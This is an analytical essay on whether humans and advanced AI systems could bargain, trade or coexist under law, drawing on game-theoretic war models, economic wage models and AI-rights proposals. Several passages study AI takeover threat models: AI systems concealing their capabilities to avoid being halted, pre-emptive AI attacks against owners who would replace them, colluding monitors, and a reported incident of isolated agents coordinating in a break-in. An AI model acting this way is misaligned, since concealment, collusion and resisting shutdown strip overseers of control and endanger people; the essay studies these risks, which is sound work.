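In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders ever fight, given that war destroys some of what they are fighting over. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1, each has an even chance of winning, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Each side can expect 0.4 from fighting, but many peaceful splits would give both more than that.

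More generally, let *p* be the first side's chance of winning and *d* the fraction of the prize that war destroys. Both sides prefer a deal to war if the first side's share lies between *p*(1 − *d*) and *p*(1 − *d*) + *d*. This range is *d* wide, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. Deterrence can therefore protect even a side that is certain to lose. If *p* is 1 and *d* is 0.2, the stronger side would accept 0.8 of the prize, and the weaker one might keep as much as 0.2.

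Deals fail for two main reasons. The sides may disagree about who would win, so their demands add up to more than the prize. Or the side growing stronger may be unable to bind itself to keep the deal, which is called a commitment problem. Robert Powell developed the second explanation in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the First World War as an example. On one account, Germany went to war largely because it feared Russia's growing power, and Russia could not credibly promise not to expand its influence later.

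In a simple example, humans and a single AI system compete for a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. Humans would win a war with probability 0.8 today but only 0.2 tomorrow. Each side loses 0.1 once if they fight, and the winner of a war today gets both prizes.

If humans fight today, they can expect 0.8 of two prizes, today's and tomorrow's, minus the 0.1 lost in fighting, or 1.5. If they keep the peace, they get at most the whole prize today, worth 1. Tomorrow the AI could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting, so it won't accept less, and humans get at most 0.3. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.3 to humans, and they do better to attack.

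| What happens | Humans get | The AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack today | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Peace, with no binding promise | At most 1.3 | At least 0.7 |
| Peace, with a binding promise of 0.6 to humans tomorrow | 1.6 | 0.4 |

The last row is better than war for both sides. The AI would make this promise today to avoid an attack, but tomorrow it would rather take 0.7 than the 0.4 it agreed to, and humans know this in advance. A promise the AI could not break would remove the reason to fight.

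Slower change and costlier war both help to keep the peace. If humans' chance of winning fell only to 0.5 tomorrow, peace could give them up to 1.6 without any promise, and they would have no reason to attack. The same is true if war costs each side 0.3 instead of 0.1, because an attack would then be worth 1.3 to humans and peace up to 1.5.

The example also assumes that the prize stays the same size. Suppose instead that the AI, if humans leave it alone, makes tomorrow's prize three times as large. Humans could then get up to 0.7 tomorrow and 1.7 altogether, which is more than the 1.5 they would get from attacking. This may be close to the situation in 2026, when people can still shut AI systems down but expect to gain a lot from keeping them. If so, the commitment problem doesn't lead to war. People knowingly choose a peace that leaves them much weaker, so a series of peaceful bargains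 can still end in dominance.

### Ways to make a promise binding

A commitment device is anything that compels a party to do what it promised. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes soft devices, which change the incentives, from hard ones, which remove options. A fine for breaking a contract is a soft device, and an army burning its boats so that it can't retreat is a hard one. Contracts and legal rights for AI systems could be soft devices if a court can still enforce them.

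AI also makes new kinds of promises possible. A human government can't show a rival what it will want in ten years, but it could train its AI systems to refuse certain orders. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could lower the risk that other countries attack to stop its AI programme. It discusses writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specification that a model must follow. At present this would do little to reassure other countries, because training sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour and they would need a way to check it.

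When an AI system makes the promise, the device has to bind an AI that may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that the terms of any such device are a bargain that depends on each side's strength at the time. People would therefore get better terms now than later. In Mohseni's version of the two-period problem, humans can't go to war but can halt the development of more capable AI after the first period. They do so if the later bargain would leave them worse off. Halting can waste gains that both sides could have shared, and a credible promise would prevent this.

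### Would humans and AI systems go to war?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AI systems with roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with people's, and the ability to plan around an opponent. He argues that both reasons deals fail would be unusually strong between such systems and people.

The two sides would struggle to agree on who would win a war. Nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory, and there have been no wars between people and machines to learn from. Many people may believe that AI will never be more than a tool, in which case they would think themselves certain to win and see nothing to negotiate. Either side might also bluff about its strength.

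An AI system might also pretend to be weak. In Mohseni's model, people would halt a highly capable AI if they knew how capable it was. Such a system hides its ability whenever it expects to gain more by continuing than it loses by hiding, after allowing for the chance of detection. A system that cares about people has the same incentive if it values continuing, so concealment would not prove that it was hostile. But concealment would leave people without the information they need to decide when to stop.

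Power is also likely to shift quickly. Goldstein expects AI systems to improve with more data and computing, sometimes in sudden jumps, and perhaps by improving themselves. Fearon has argued that rational parties can often keep renegotiating when power shifts smoothly, so the jumps are the most dangerous. Some disputes would be about power itself. Agreeing to an off-switch would weaken an AI system in every later negotiation, while being allowed a little self-improvement would make it a little stronger. Countries have the same trouble dividing a strategic hilltop, because whoever holds it gains an advantage in the next dispute.

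Goldstein's third concern is how far a war would spread once it began. In his model, each side chooses between limited and total war. Each gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a side does better to choose limited war only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

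Human enemies have often limited their wars by stopping at obvious points, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points and observed that they work best when they apply to both sides. An army may spare the enemy's cities to protect its own. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and germs can't harm software, so limits on bombing cities or using biological weapons might protect only humans. AI data centres may also stand inside human cities, where people could not bomb them without killing other people.

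Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, capping how fast they grow, and giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. The territory would give the AI systems something to lose, but they could also build weapons there out of human sight.

Fear of an attack may also make one more likely. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which people choose whether to trust an AI system or strike first, while the system chooses whether to cooperate or fight. Peace can be stable if neither side has reason to attack. But if the system has enough incentive to seize control, the only stable outcome is that both attack, and expecting people to strike may increase that incentive. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*,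 had already criticized writers on AI risk for neglecting the possibility that an AI would attack because it regards people as a threat.

All these models treat AI systems as a party with aims of its own, but in 2026 AI systems mostly work for companies, and the disputes that could lead to war are between governments. Another limit, which Goldstein acknowledges, is that his analysis applies only while the two sides are roughly comparable. If AI keeps improving, that period could be short.

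### How deterrence wears out

Mohseni's model shows how people's bargaining position would weaken over that period. An AI system that doesn't care about people at all would leave them as well off as they were before AI only if they had enough leverage. Their leverage is the sum of what they supply to the AI and the damage they could do to it, each measured as a fraction of what the AI could produce at full strength. That sum has to exceed the share of resources that people need to live as well as before.

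Suppose AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands. In Mohseni's formula, people then need a fifth of everything to be as well off as before. If the AI could produce 90 percent as much without them, their cooperation is worth 10 percent of its output. If they could also destroy 5 percent of that output, their total leverage is 15 percent. That's less than the fifth they need, so the AI wouldn't accept any deal that gave them enough.

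A threat also loses force as the AI grows. An attack that would destroy 5% of its output today would destroy only 0.5% once that output had grown tenfold. To keep the threat as strong, people would have to increase the damage they could do as fast as the AI increased its production. Nuclear deterrence has depended less on keeping pace in this way, because a few warheads can still destroy a city however rich the country around it becomes.

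Mohseni accepts an important exception, in which an AI system can get all it wants without taking anything people have. People would then lose nothing if bargaining failed, so they would need no leverage. Whether this would happen depends on how much the system wants, which is the subject of the goals premise that Bales identified.

### Proposals for keeping rivals in check

In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (Wired, 2023), the science-fiction writer David Brin proposed that AI systems police one another. Each would have a separate, registered identity tied to particular hardware, so that others could tell which system had done what. The systems would then compete, and some could profit by exposing the misdeeds of others. Brin models this on how people respond to a clever lawyer in court, by hiring one of their own.

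The comparison with lawyers is a good one, but it also shows what people would need. A client with no legal training can still dismiss a lawyer, complain to a judge and see who won. If two AI systems accuse each other of fraud in terms that no person can follow, people will need an independent way to tell which is telling the truth. They will also need to keep control of the winning system's reward.

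Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, worries more about companies, governments and other concentrations of human power. In the essay *Balance of power* (December 2025), he argues that large organizations used to be limited because they became harder to run as they grew, and because their knowledge leaked out as staff changed jobs and rivals copied their products. He says both limits are weakening. Automation lets a company expand without hiring and supervising thousands more people, and products that run on a company's own servers are harder to copy because customers can't take them apart.

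Buterin's answer is to force technology to spread. Existing examples include the European Union's rule that phones must use a common charging port, bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, and software licences that require anyone who distributes a modified program to share its code. Such measures directly address the causes of a lasting lead. But spreading an AI capability also spreads the means to misuse it, so Buterin wants technologies that favour defence to develop alongside. His proposal would do more to help people resist other people than to help them resist the AI systems that everybody would then have.

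In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest using sabotage as a deterrent, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals can spy on the project, corrupt its training runs or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Knowing this, no state should make the attempt. They think something like this already exists, because data centres are large and vulnerable. To make it more stable, they want governments to agree on how they would escalate and to build data centres far from cities.

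The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but a nuclear power can wait until an enemy has attacked and then retaliate, while a saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds. The saboteur must therefore know how close the rival is. Even METR's staff, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could estimate only roughly how fast Anthropic's models were improving. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less, so it might strike too late or attack a project that posed no danger.

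In the two-period example, humans attacked because they stood to lose less from war than from waiting. An attacker loses much less through sabotage than through war. The threat of sabotage would keep the peace if it persuaded every state to hold back, but a state that doubted the threat was working would have good reason to carry it out.

The AI Futures Project published a more detailed plan in July 2026 in *AI 2040*, a scenario whose authors include Kokotajlo and Lifland. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Governments also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's AI hardware. These measures fit the bargaining model well. Public research makes it easier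 to agree on who is ahead, slower progress makes the balance of power shift more slowly, and the threat to hardware gives each side more to lose by breaking the deal.

The authors recommend the plan but don't predict that governments will adopt it. If the present race continues, they expect that people will lose control of AI or a tiny group will control everything. Even in the scenario, the balance is temporary, because humanity hands authority to AI systems in 2040.

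Critics have mostly attacked the plan's politics. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's launch post, a reader asked why a frightened American government would leave superintelligence to private companies when it could use the Defense Production Act, or follow the precedent of earlier nationalizations, to take them over. Nationalization could turn dozens of independent companies into a handful of state programmes, which would remove one of the plan's main protections. A coup of the kind Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe would also be easier, because a head of state would already control the most capable systems.

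Other critics doubt that the two countries must race unless a treaty stops them. Leaders in Washington and Beijing may fear what AI will do to their power at home more than they fear each other, and may slow down for that reason. Planning for a race could even help cause one. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up its nuclear forces, which is a declining power's best move in the two-period example. The United States didn't attack, and no nuclear war followed. One lucky outcome doesn't prove von Neumann wrong about the odds, but it does show that governments have motives and doubts that a model with four numbers leaves out.

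### A balance that leaves people out

Even if one of these plans works and no AI system or company can defeat the rest, people may still have no place in the arrangement. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves in three rounds, partly so that none of them would gain on the others. They preserved the balance of power, but Poland no longer existed as a state. By contrast, the great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839, partly because none of them wanted a rival to control the country, and the guarantee held for 75 years.

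People among rival AI systems could end up like either country. They would be safer if every system would rather leave them alone than see a competitor take their land and energy, but in danger if the systems could agree on how to divide that land and energy. Competition for human help wouldn't remove the danger. Mohseni finds that it can raise people's share only up to the value of what they add to AI production, which falls to nothing once AI systems no longer need their help.

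Most of the rivals today are companies and governments run by people, so a balance among them protects at least those people, and usually their customers and citizens too. That protection weakens as these organizations let AI systems make more of their decisions.

Another problem with Brin's plan is that AI systems that are supposed to watch one another may cooperate instead. In July 2026, according to METR, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated with one another and took part in a break-in at another company. This is some evidence that agents don't stay separate just because they are supposed to. But agents from one company with similar tasks have unusually good reasons to work together, so the incident isn't evidence that AI systems in general would unite against people.

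Schelling observed that a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if the mob can't coordinate. Goldstein therefore suggests building AI systems with many different designs, which might have more trouble coordinating. This conflicts somewhat with efficiency, because a company saves money by running millions of copies of its best model. Those copies can easily predict one another, which could help them coordinate.

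Mohseni calculates when AI monitors would stop working. Suppose that some AI systems leave a fifth of their resources for people while hostile ones keep everything, and that systems with more resources spread faster. If all the monitors are honest, they catch 80 percent of the hostile systems and take half of each one's resources. Hostile systems then lose 40 percent on average, twice the 20 percent they gain by leaving people nothing, so they die out.

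But if the monitors come from the same population as the systems they watch, some of them will be hostile too, and in the model hostile monitors catch nothing. With the numbers above, hostile systems still die out if they start as less than half of the population, but above that share they take over. If honest monitors caught only 50 percent, the threshold would fall to a fifth of the population. Monitors from a separate source, such as older models or human inspectors, would not turn hostile along with the systems they watch, but they would have to catch systems more capable than themselves.

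## Trade and wages: whether humans could still earn a living beside better workers

People who can neither defeat AI systems nor reliably police them might still be safe if they were worth trading with. Even if a machine did every job better, people wouldn't necessarily be left without work, for a reason the economist David Ricardo explained in 1817.

### How a worse worker can gain from trade

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can produce 100 units of research or 100 units of food, while a person can produce 1 unit of research or 2 of food. The AI is 100 times as productive as the person at research but only 50 times as productive at food. The AI gives up one unit of research for each unit of food it produces, while the person gives up only half a unit, so the person has a comparative advantage in food.

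Both sides gain if a unit of food trades for between half a unit and one unit of research. At 0.75, a person who grows food for the whole hour can keep one unit and trade the other for 0.75 units of research. Without trade, the same hour would have produced one unit of food and only 0.5 units of research. The AI gives up 0.75 units of research for a unit of food, instead of the whole unit it would give up by growing the food itself.

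The AI gains little from the trade. Even at the lowest price the person would accept, an hour of the person's work saves it one unit of research, or 1 percent of what it makes in an hour. It would never pay more than 2 units for that hour, since it could grow the food itself in 72 seconds. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that comparative advantage implies some human work will stay valuable, but doesn't determine the wage, the number of jobs or who gets the gains.

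### When the land is worth more than the worker

Ricardo compared two countries and assumed that each would keep its own workers and resources. But people need resources to live, and machines could use the same ones. The land that grows a person's food could hold solar panels, and the electricity that heats a home could run computers.

Suppose that the land and energy that support a person for an hour could instead run the AI for three minutes. In that time the AI makes 5 units of food or research, while the person makes at most 2 in an hour. AI users can therefore pay up to 5 units for the land and energy. If competition drives the price that high, a wage of 2 units covers only 40 percent of the cost of living. The AI needs 72 seconds to make 2 units, so once the resources that keep a person alive for an hour could run it for longer than that, AI users can outbid anyone who lives on wages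 alone.

Comparative advantage still holds here. The person does best by growing food and can sell it, but can't live on the proceeds. Someone who owns the land is much better off, and can live on it or rent it out for 5 units an hour.

### Smith, Yudkowsky and scarce computing

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith makes the best-known case that people could keep well-paid work. He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything. But AI needs computing power, or compute, which is always finite and which human brains don't use, so he argues that the owners of compute will save it for the most valuable jobs.

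In Smith's example, a unit of compute can do $1,000 worth of work as a doctor or $2,000 worth as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor's hour is worth $200. The AI is five times as good a doctor as the human. But using it as a doctor would give up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medicine, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient.

This arrangement lasts only while compute stays expensive. Suppose one AI appointment does a patient as much good as five human ones, and new chips cut the price of a unit of compute to $500. A patient can then buy the equivalent of a human appointment for $100 of compute, so the human doctor can't charge more than that. If the price falls to $50 a unit, the limit falls to $10.

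Smith replies that comparative advantage would still matter however much compute there was. Smith argues that a society with more AI is richer and its spending raises the value of AI's best uses, so diverting AI to lesser jobs means giving up more and more value. This could happen, but only if demand for compute grows faster than supply, which comparative advantage doesn't guarantee.

Smith also recognizes that AI and people both need energy. If companies could turn energy into compute without limit, they might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. Smith thinks this probably won't happen, because chips are very hard to make and the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Smith also expects most governments to step in before people starve. Smith republished the essay in 2026 with a new introduction that put the danger first. In it, Smith warned that AI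 could take too much land and energy, and called for some legal limit on data centres.

Yudkowsky had described the same danger in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He was responding to enthusiasts for rapid AI development, not to Smith. They had argued that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, but Yudkowsky compares asking for that light to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune, which Arnault could easily afford but has no reason to give.

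Selling Arnault something for $77 is also hard, because he has to want it and be unable to get it more cheaply elsewhere. Similarly, people could buy their sunlight from a superintelligence only if they used it to make something the superintelligence valued more than what it could make with the same light itself. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. Native Americans could have traded profitably with European settlers, but their labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the settlers than the land they lived on.

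Smith and Yudkowsky agree on surprisingly much of the economics. Both accept that people lose if AI can make better use of the resources people need to live. Smith mostly imagines AI that people own and governments can tax, while Yudkowsky imagines superintelligences that answer to nobody and always want more. Trade alone doesn't protect people in either case. Smith relies on chips staying expensive and, if they get cheap, on governments strong enough to enforce a limit.

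### What happened to horses

American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things, but tractors and trucks reduced the value of that work below the cost of a horse's upkeep. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, Korinek (2019) quotes the economist Wassily Leontief, who predicted in 1983 that human workers would become less important in the same way.

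Smith thinks city land for stables and the time people spent looking after horses mattered most, because food was getting cheaper. On farms, feed mattered too. Around the peak, roughly a quarter of American cropland grew feed for horses and mules, and tractors freed that land for other crops.

The analogy fails on ownership because horses, unlike people, couldn't buy shares in a tractor company. Like Moravec's marsupials, they also couldn't tax their rivals. Their owners got the benefits of the new machines and decided how many horses to breed. The horse population later recovered somewhat. The American Horse Council, an industry group, estimated that the United States had about 7 million horses in 2017, mostly for riding, racing and showing, and people kept them because they liked horses. A human population that depended on the affection of AI systems might also survive, but it wouldn't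 decide its own size.

### Three models of the human wage

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson works out what happens to wages when companies can copy workers. He starts from the fact that machines can both help workers and replace them. Doing one job better makes the other jobs more valuable, so while computers do only a few jobs, cheaper computers raise wages. Once machines can do the human jobs as well, total labour is the work of humans plus the work of the machines that can replace them, and employers won't pay a person more than it costs to use a machine.

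Suppose such a machine costs $100,000, investors want a 10 percent return, and the price of machines halves every two years. The machine loses about $29,000 in value in its first year, so it has to earn about $39,000 that year to be worth buying. A person who does the same work can't earn more than that. Two years later the limit is half as high, and it keeps falling, perhaps below what a person needs to live.

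World output meanwhile grows much faster, because companies can build new workers as they need them. With what Hanson calls conservative numbers, annual growth rises from 4.3 to 45 percent. At these rates, after ten years wages would be a thirty-second of what they were, and output would have grown about ninetyfold. Someone who owned a fixed share of the world's capital would become enormously rich, while someone who had only a wage might starve.

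Wages could keep rising if people still preferred humans for some services, such as waiting tables, where having a human waiter is a mark of status. In Hanson's model, wages would grow along with world output if labour's weight in production fell from 25 percent to 5 percent instead of to zero. But the demand for human workers has to come from people with money to spend, or from AI systems that share their preference for humans.

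Hanson's model does not include a fixed supply of land or energy. Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, makes that limit central to his model. He treats humans and AI agents as two kinds of entity that both consume resources, work and multiply. Humans need food and machines need electricity, but each kind can grow in number only if it gets more than it needs to maintain itself.

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, gives a simple case in which human and machine labour are interchangeable. If machines multiply until each one earns just its upkeep, the human wage as a fraction of the human cost of living is

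(human output ÷ human upkeep) ÷ (machine output ÷ machine upkeep).

In the farming example, the same resources produce 2 units when a person uses them and 5 when an AI does, so the ratio is again 40 percent. If machines keep improving and people don't, this ratio falls toward zero, and the human population eventually falls with it.

Korinek finds three exceptions. People may own everything, including the machines. AI may have no use for the scarce resources that people live on. Or AI may depend on something that only human labour can provide. The last two become less likely as AI becomes more capable, since a system that can do more jobs needs less human help and can use more kinds of resources. The first depends on law, so *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) suggests reserving some property rights for humans or guaranteeing everyone a subsistence income.

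Korinek also argues that an economy made up only of machines could keep running, because machines can buy from one another to maintain and multiply themselves. This contradicts the common view that companies will always need people as customers. Businesses already spend a good deal on machines. By Korinek's accounting, investment made up 18 percent of American output in 2018 and human consumption 68 percent.

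Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, reaches a less frightening result in *We Won't be Missed*. In his model, AI can do every kind of work given enough compute, and the supply of compute grows without limit. Some work, such as producing energy, is a bottleneck because the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Other work, perhaps including hospitality and the arts, is supplementary, meaning growth can continue even if the amount of that work never increases.

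AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, including any that people also do. If people alone did some of it, as comparative advantage might suggest, their limited numbers would soon hold back everything else. In the farming example, AI systems that needed more food than people could grow would grow the rest themselves. Food would then sell for one unit of research, the top of the range, so people would get all the gains from trade but never more than 2 units an hour.

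In general, a worker's wage can't exceed *A* × *C*, where *A* is the output added by an extra unit of compute and *C* is the compute needed to do the same work. As compute grows, *A* levels off, so wages stop rising while the economy keeps growing. This contradicts Smith's claim that the cost of diverting AI to lesser jobs rises without limit. Supplementary work that people still do pays less than *A* × *C*, since otherwise companies would automate it too.

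Labour's share of income falls toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers could perform about 10^21 in 2023. Eight billion brains would perform 8,000 to 8 million times as many operations as those computers, so by this measure people still do nearly all of the world's thinking. The measure is crude, because a program may need far more or far fewer operations than a brain for a given job.

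Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they didn't, some of them could leave, set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. A result in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) fits this idea. In one stable outcome of a model with two powerful AI agents and two weaker humans, each pair buys only from its own kind.

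But such a zone would have to compete with AI users for land and energy. Restrepo accepts that the guarantee fails if anything besides compute and human skill is scarce. He adds that wages and land rents together would still rise, which helps people who own land. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also object that his comparison is with a world without any automation. Today's workers already benefit from partial automation and could lose from the rest, especially if AI takes over their most expert tasks.

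| Model | What limits AI | What happens to human wages | What could keep them up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | Scarce compute | They may rise as society gets richer | Expensive chips, or legal limits on AI's use of land and energy |
| Hanson | The cost of computers, which keeps falling | They fall along with that cost | A lasting demand for human service |
| Korinek | Land and energy | They fall toward zero as machines improve | Human work that AI can't do without, or resources that AI doesn't want |
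| Restrepo | Compute, which keeps growing | They level off at the value of the compute that could replace the worker | Work that takes a lot of compute to copy |

In all three formal models, wages don't grow once machines can do everything, unless somebody specifically wants human work. Workers can live on their wages in Restrepo's model but not in Korinek's, mainly because Restrepo leaves out competition for land and energy. His model is therefore a better guide to the years when chips are the bottleneck, and Korinek's to a later period when AI has filled much of the available space.

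### Living on capital

If people can't live on wages, they could live on rents, dividends and interest. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ask who would have this income. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

They think Piketty was wrong about the past. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so as owners accumulate capital, each unit earns less and workers become more valuable. But if robots can use the hammers, owners no longer need workers and can keep adding capital without driving down their returns. Nearly all income would eventually go to those who were richest at the start and saved the most.

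Most people would start with very little wealth. About a quarter of Americans have none or are in debt, and 42 percent owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in housing, which isn't used to build or run AI. The Gini coefficient for American incomes is 0.42, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all of it). Trammell and Patel think full automation could raise it to about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been combining cheap labour with imported machines.

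Trammell and Patel propose a steep worldwide tax on capital. It would have to cover nearly every country because robot factories could move almost anywhere, and a country that attracted enough of them might outgrow the countries that tried to punish it.

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts both the forecast and the remedy. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that capital's share of income could rise to 60 or 80 percent without reaching 100. Labour's share would vanish only if human work became worthless or capital grew forever, and investors will keep adding capital only while doing so is profitable. Fast progress makes old machines obsolete, which raises the return that new ones must earn. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a return of 3 percent, a new machine has to earn 33 percent a year, however many machines already exist.

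Albrecht also argues that a capital tax would hurt workers. If savers insist on a fixed return after tax, they will build fewer machines until the return before tax rises, and wages will fall as a result. This is a serious problem while most people live on wages. Once wages are below the cost of living, losing part of them matters much less to people than receiving the proceeds of the tax.

In *Dos Capital* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz questions whether the owners of capital would still be human. He points out that if AI systems could own property, they would be the best investors and would gradually acquire nearly everything. Suppose people own 99 percent of all capital and AI systems 1 percent, and capital earns 20 percent a year. If people spend half of their returns and AI systems reinvest all of theirs, the AI systems will own half of everything after about 53 years. Human wealth would have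 grown more than 150-fold by then. People would be far richer but would still be losing influence, as the English aristocracy did. They would be disempowered in absolute terms only if the price of land and food rose even faster than their wealth.

A ban on AI property would prevent this, as long as people kept control of the companies that used AI on their behalf. Mowshowitz doubts that superintelligent systems would respect human property in any case. But if people kept control, the world would be so rich that a very small tax could support everyone in comfort. The hard part would be keeping enough power to collect the tax.

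### What the labour market shows so far

Decades of automation haven't pushed typical American wages down. Smith points out that the median American earned about 50 percent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. According to Trammell and Patel, capital's share of income in the developed world has stayed between 20 and 40 percent. Both facts fit the early stage of Hanson's model, when machines do only some jobs and make the others more valuable. They are weak evidence about what happens once machines can do every job.

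Employers may also keep people long after machines can do the work. In a 2024 analysis that Thompson and colleagues cite, Maja Svanberg and others estimated that employing people for visual tasks computers could already do would still be cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Language models may spread faster, because one model can do many kinds of office work.

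The cost of AI gives a rough idea of how close Hanson's limit is. An hour of an agent's work costs a little over $50 at list prices, based on OpenAI's October figures. That's less than many professionals cost their employers, but the agents still fail too often to replace them. If the agents became reliable and their price halved every two years, they would cost about $13 an hour after four years and $3 after eight.

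AI has barely begun to compete with people for energy. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. Their demand is growing quickly and may raise electricity prices in some places, but AI is nowhere near making heating or food unaffordable.

Economic growth has not taken off either. In his paper, Hanson cited a projection, with large uncertainty, that the world economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. At recent growth rates, it still takes more than twenty years to double.

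## Law and property: whether rights could bind stronger minds

People who can no longer live on wages would have to live on what they own, but a title to land or shares has value only while others respect it. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* gives the fullest description of a world where property rights hold, the Libertarian Utopia, in which land is split into machine zones, human-only zones and mixed zones.

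Tegmark doubts that this would be stable. The superintelligences could take the human zones whenever they liked, so they would need a lasting reason not to. Stability would also require several superintelligences of roughly equal strength, because if one subdued the rest, it could decide what people were allowed to own.

### Shared law instead of shared values

Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, argues that stronger minds could have a reason to respect the rights of weaker ones. He had asked his undergraduates what kind of future robots they would want, and most wanted weak ones that were short, stupid and easy to kill. Hanson compares this with choosing a country to move to. Nobody picks one because its inhabitants are sickly, and few people study surveys of its values first. People want a place where their skills are in demand, goods are cheap and nobody robs them.

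Once robots are vastly more capable than people, the choice is more like picking a country to retire in. Retirees don't need jobs there, but they need the locals to respect their savings. Hanson expects human savings to buy a comfortable place in the robots' world, provided the robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves.

If a court lets a bank empty a pensioner's account, every other customer has reason to worry, including the rich ones. AI systems might worry in the same way. The most capable system of one year will be out of date a few years later, so it has an interest in a rule that the strong may not rob the weak. But pensioners today also have other protections, since they vote and many have children who care about them.

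*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, objects that trading with the world economy is a poor substitute for a world economy that wants above all to please you. That's true, but somebody would have to give AI systems this wish and make sure their successors kept it. Chalmers's ideal was a proof that AI systems, and every system they went on to build, would have good values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson says it would be far easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to keep particular loyalties.

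A reader of the 2009 post raised a harder problem. If engineers can build robots that want to obey the law, they can presumably build in other good values too. If they can't, it isn't clear why the robots would obey. Hanson's argument therefore depends on robots obeying out of self-interest. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) try to work out when they would.

### AI systems under present law

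Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. It has no rights or duties of its own, and the owner may copy, restrict, alter or delete it. Anyone who makes a deal with an AI system can refuse to pay, and the owner can take whatever it earns. Companies aren't human either, but they have legal personhood, so they can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies it to AI, animals and features of the natural environment. North Dakota followed in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from recognizing an AI system as a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property, running companies or marrying. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons",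 but the Commission never proposed doing so.

Denying personhood to AI keeps its owners responsible for what it does. In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about fares, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay. But the law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law may let an AI system control a limited liability company with no human members, which would itself be a legal person.

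### From attack to trade

Salib and Goldstein think current law makes war between people and capable AI systems likely. Suppose a company owns a system whose goals overlap with its own by 40 percent, and could replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The company will want to switch the first system off, and courts and police will support the company. A system that expects this has reason to attack first, targeting both the company and everyone who would help it.

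In their model, each side can attack or ignore the other. An attack is an attempt to disable or control the other side permanently.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

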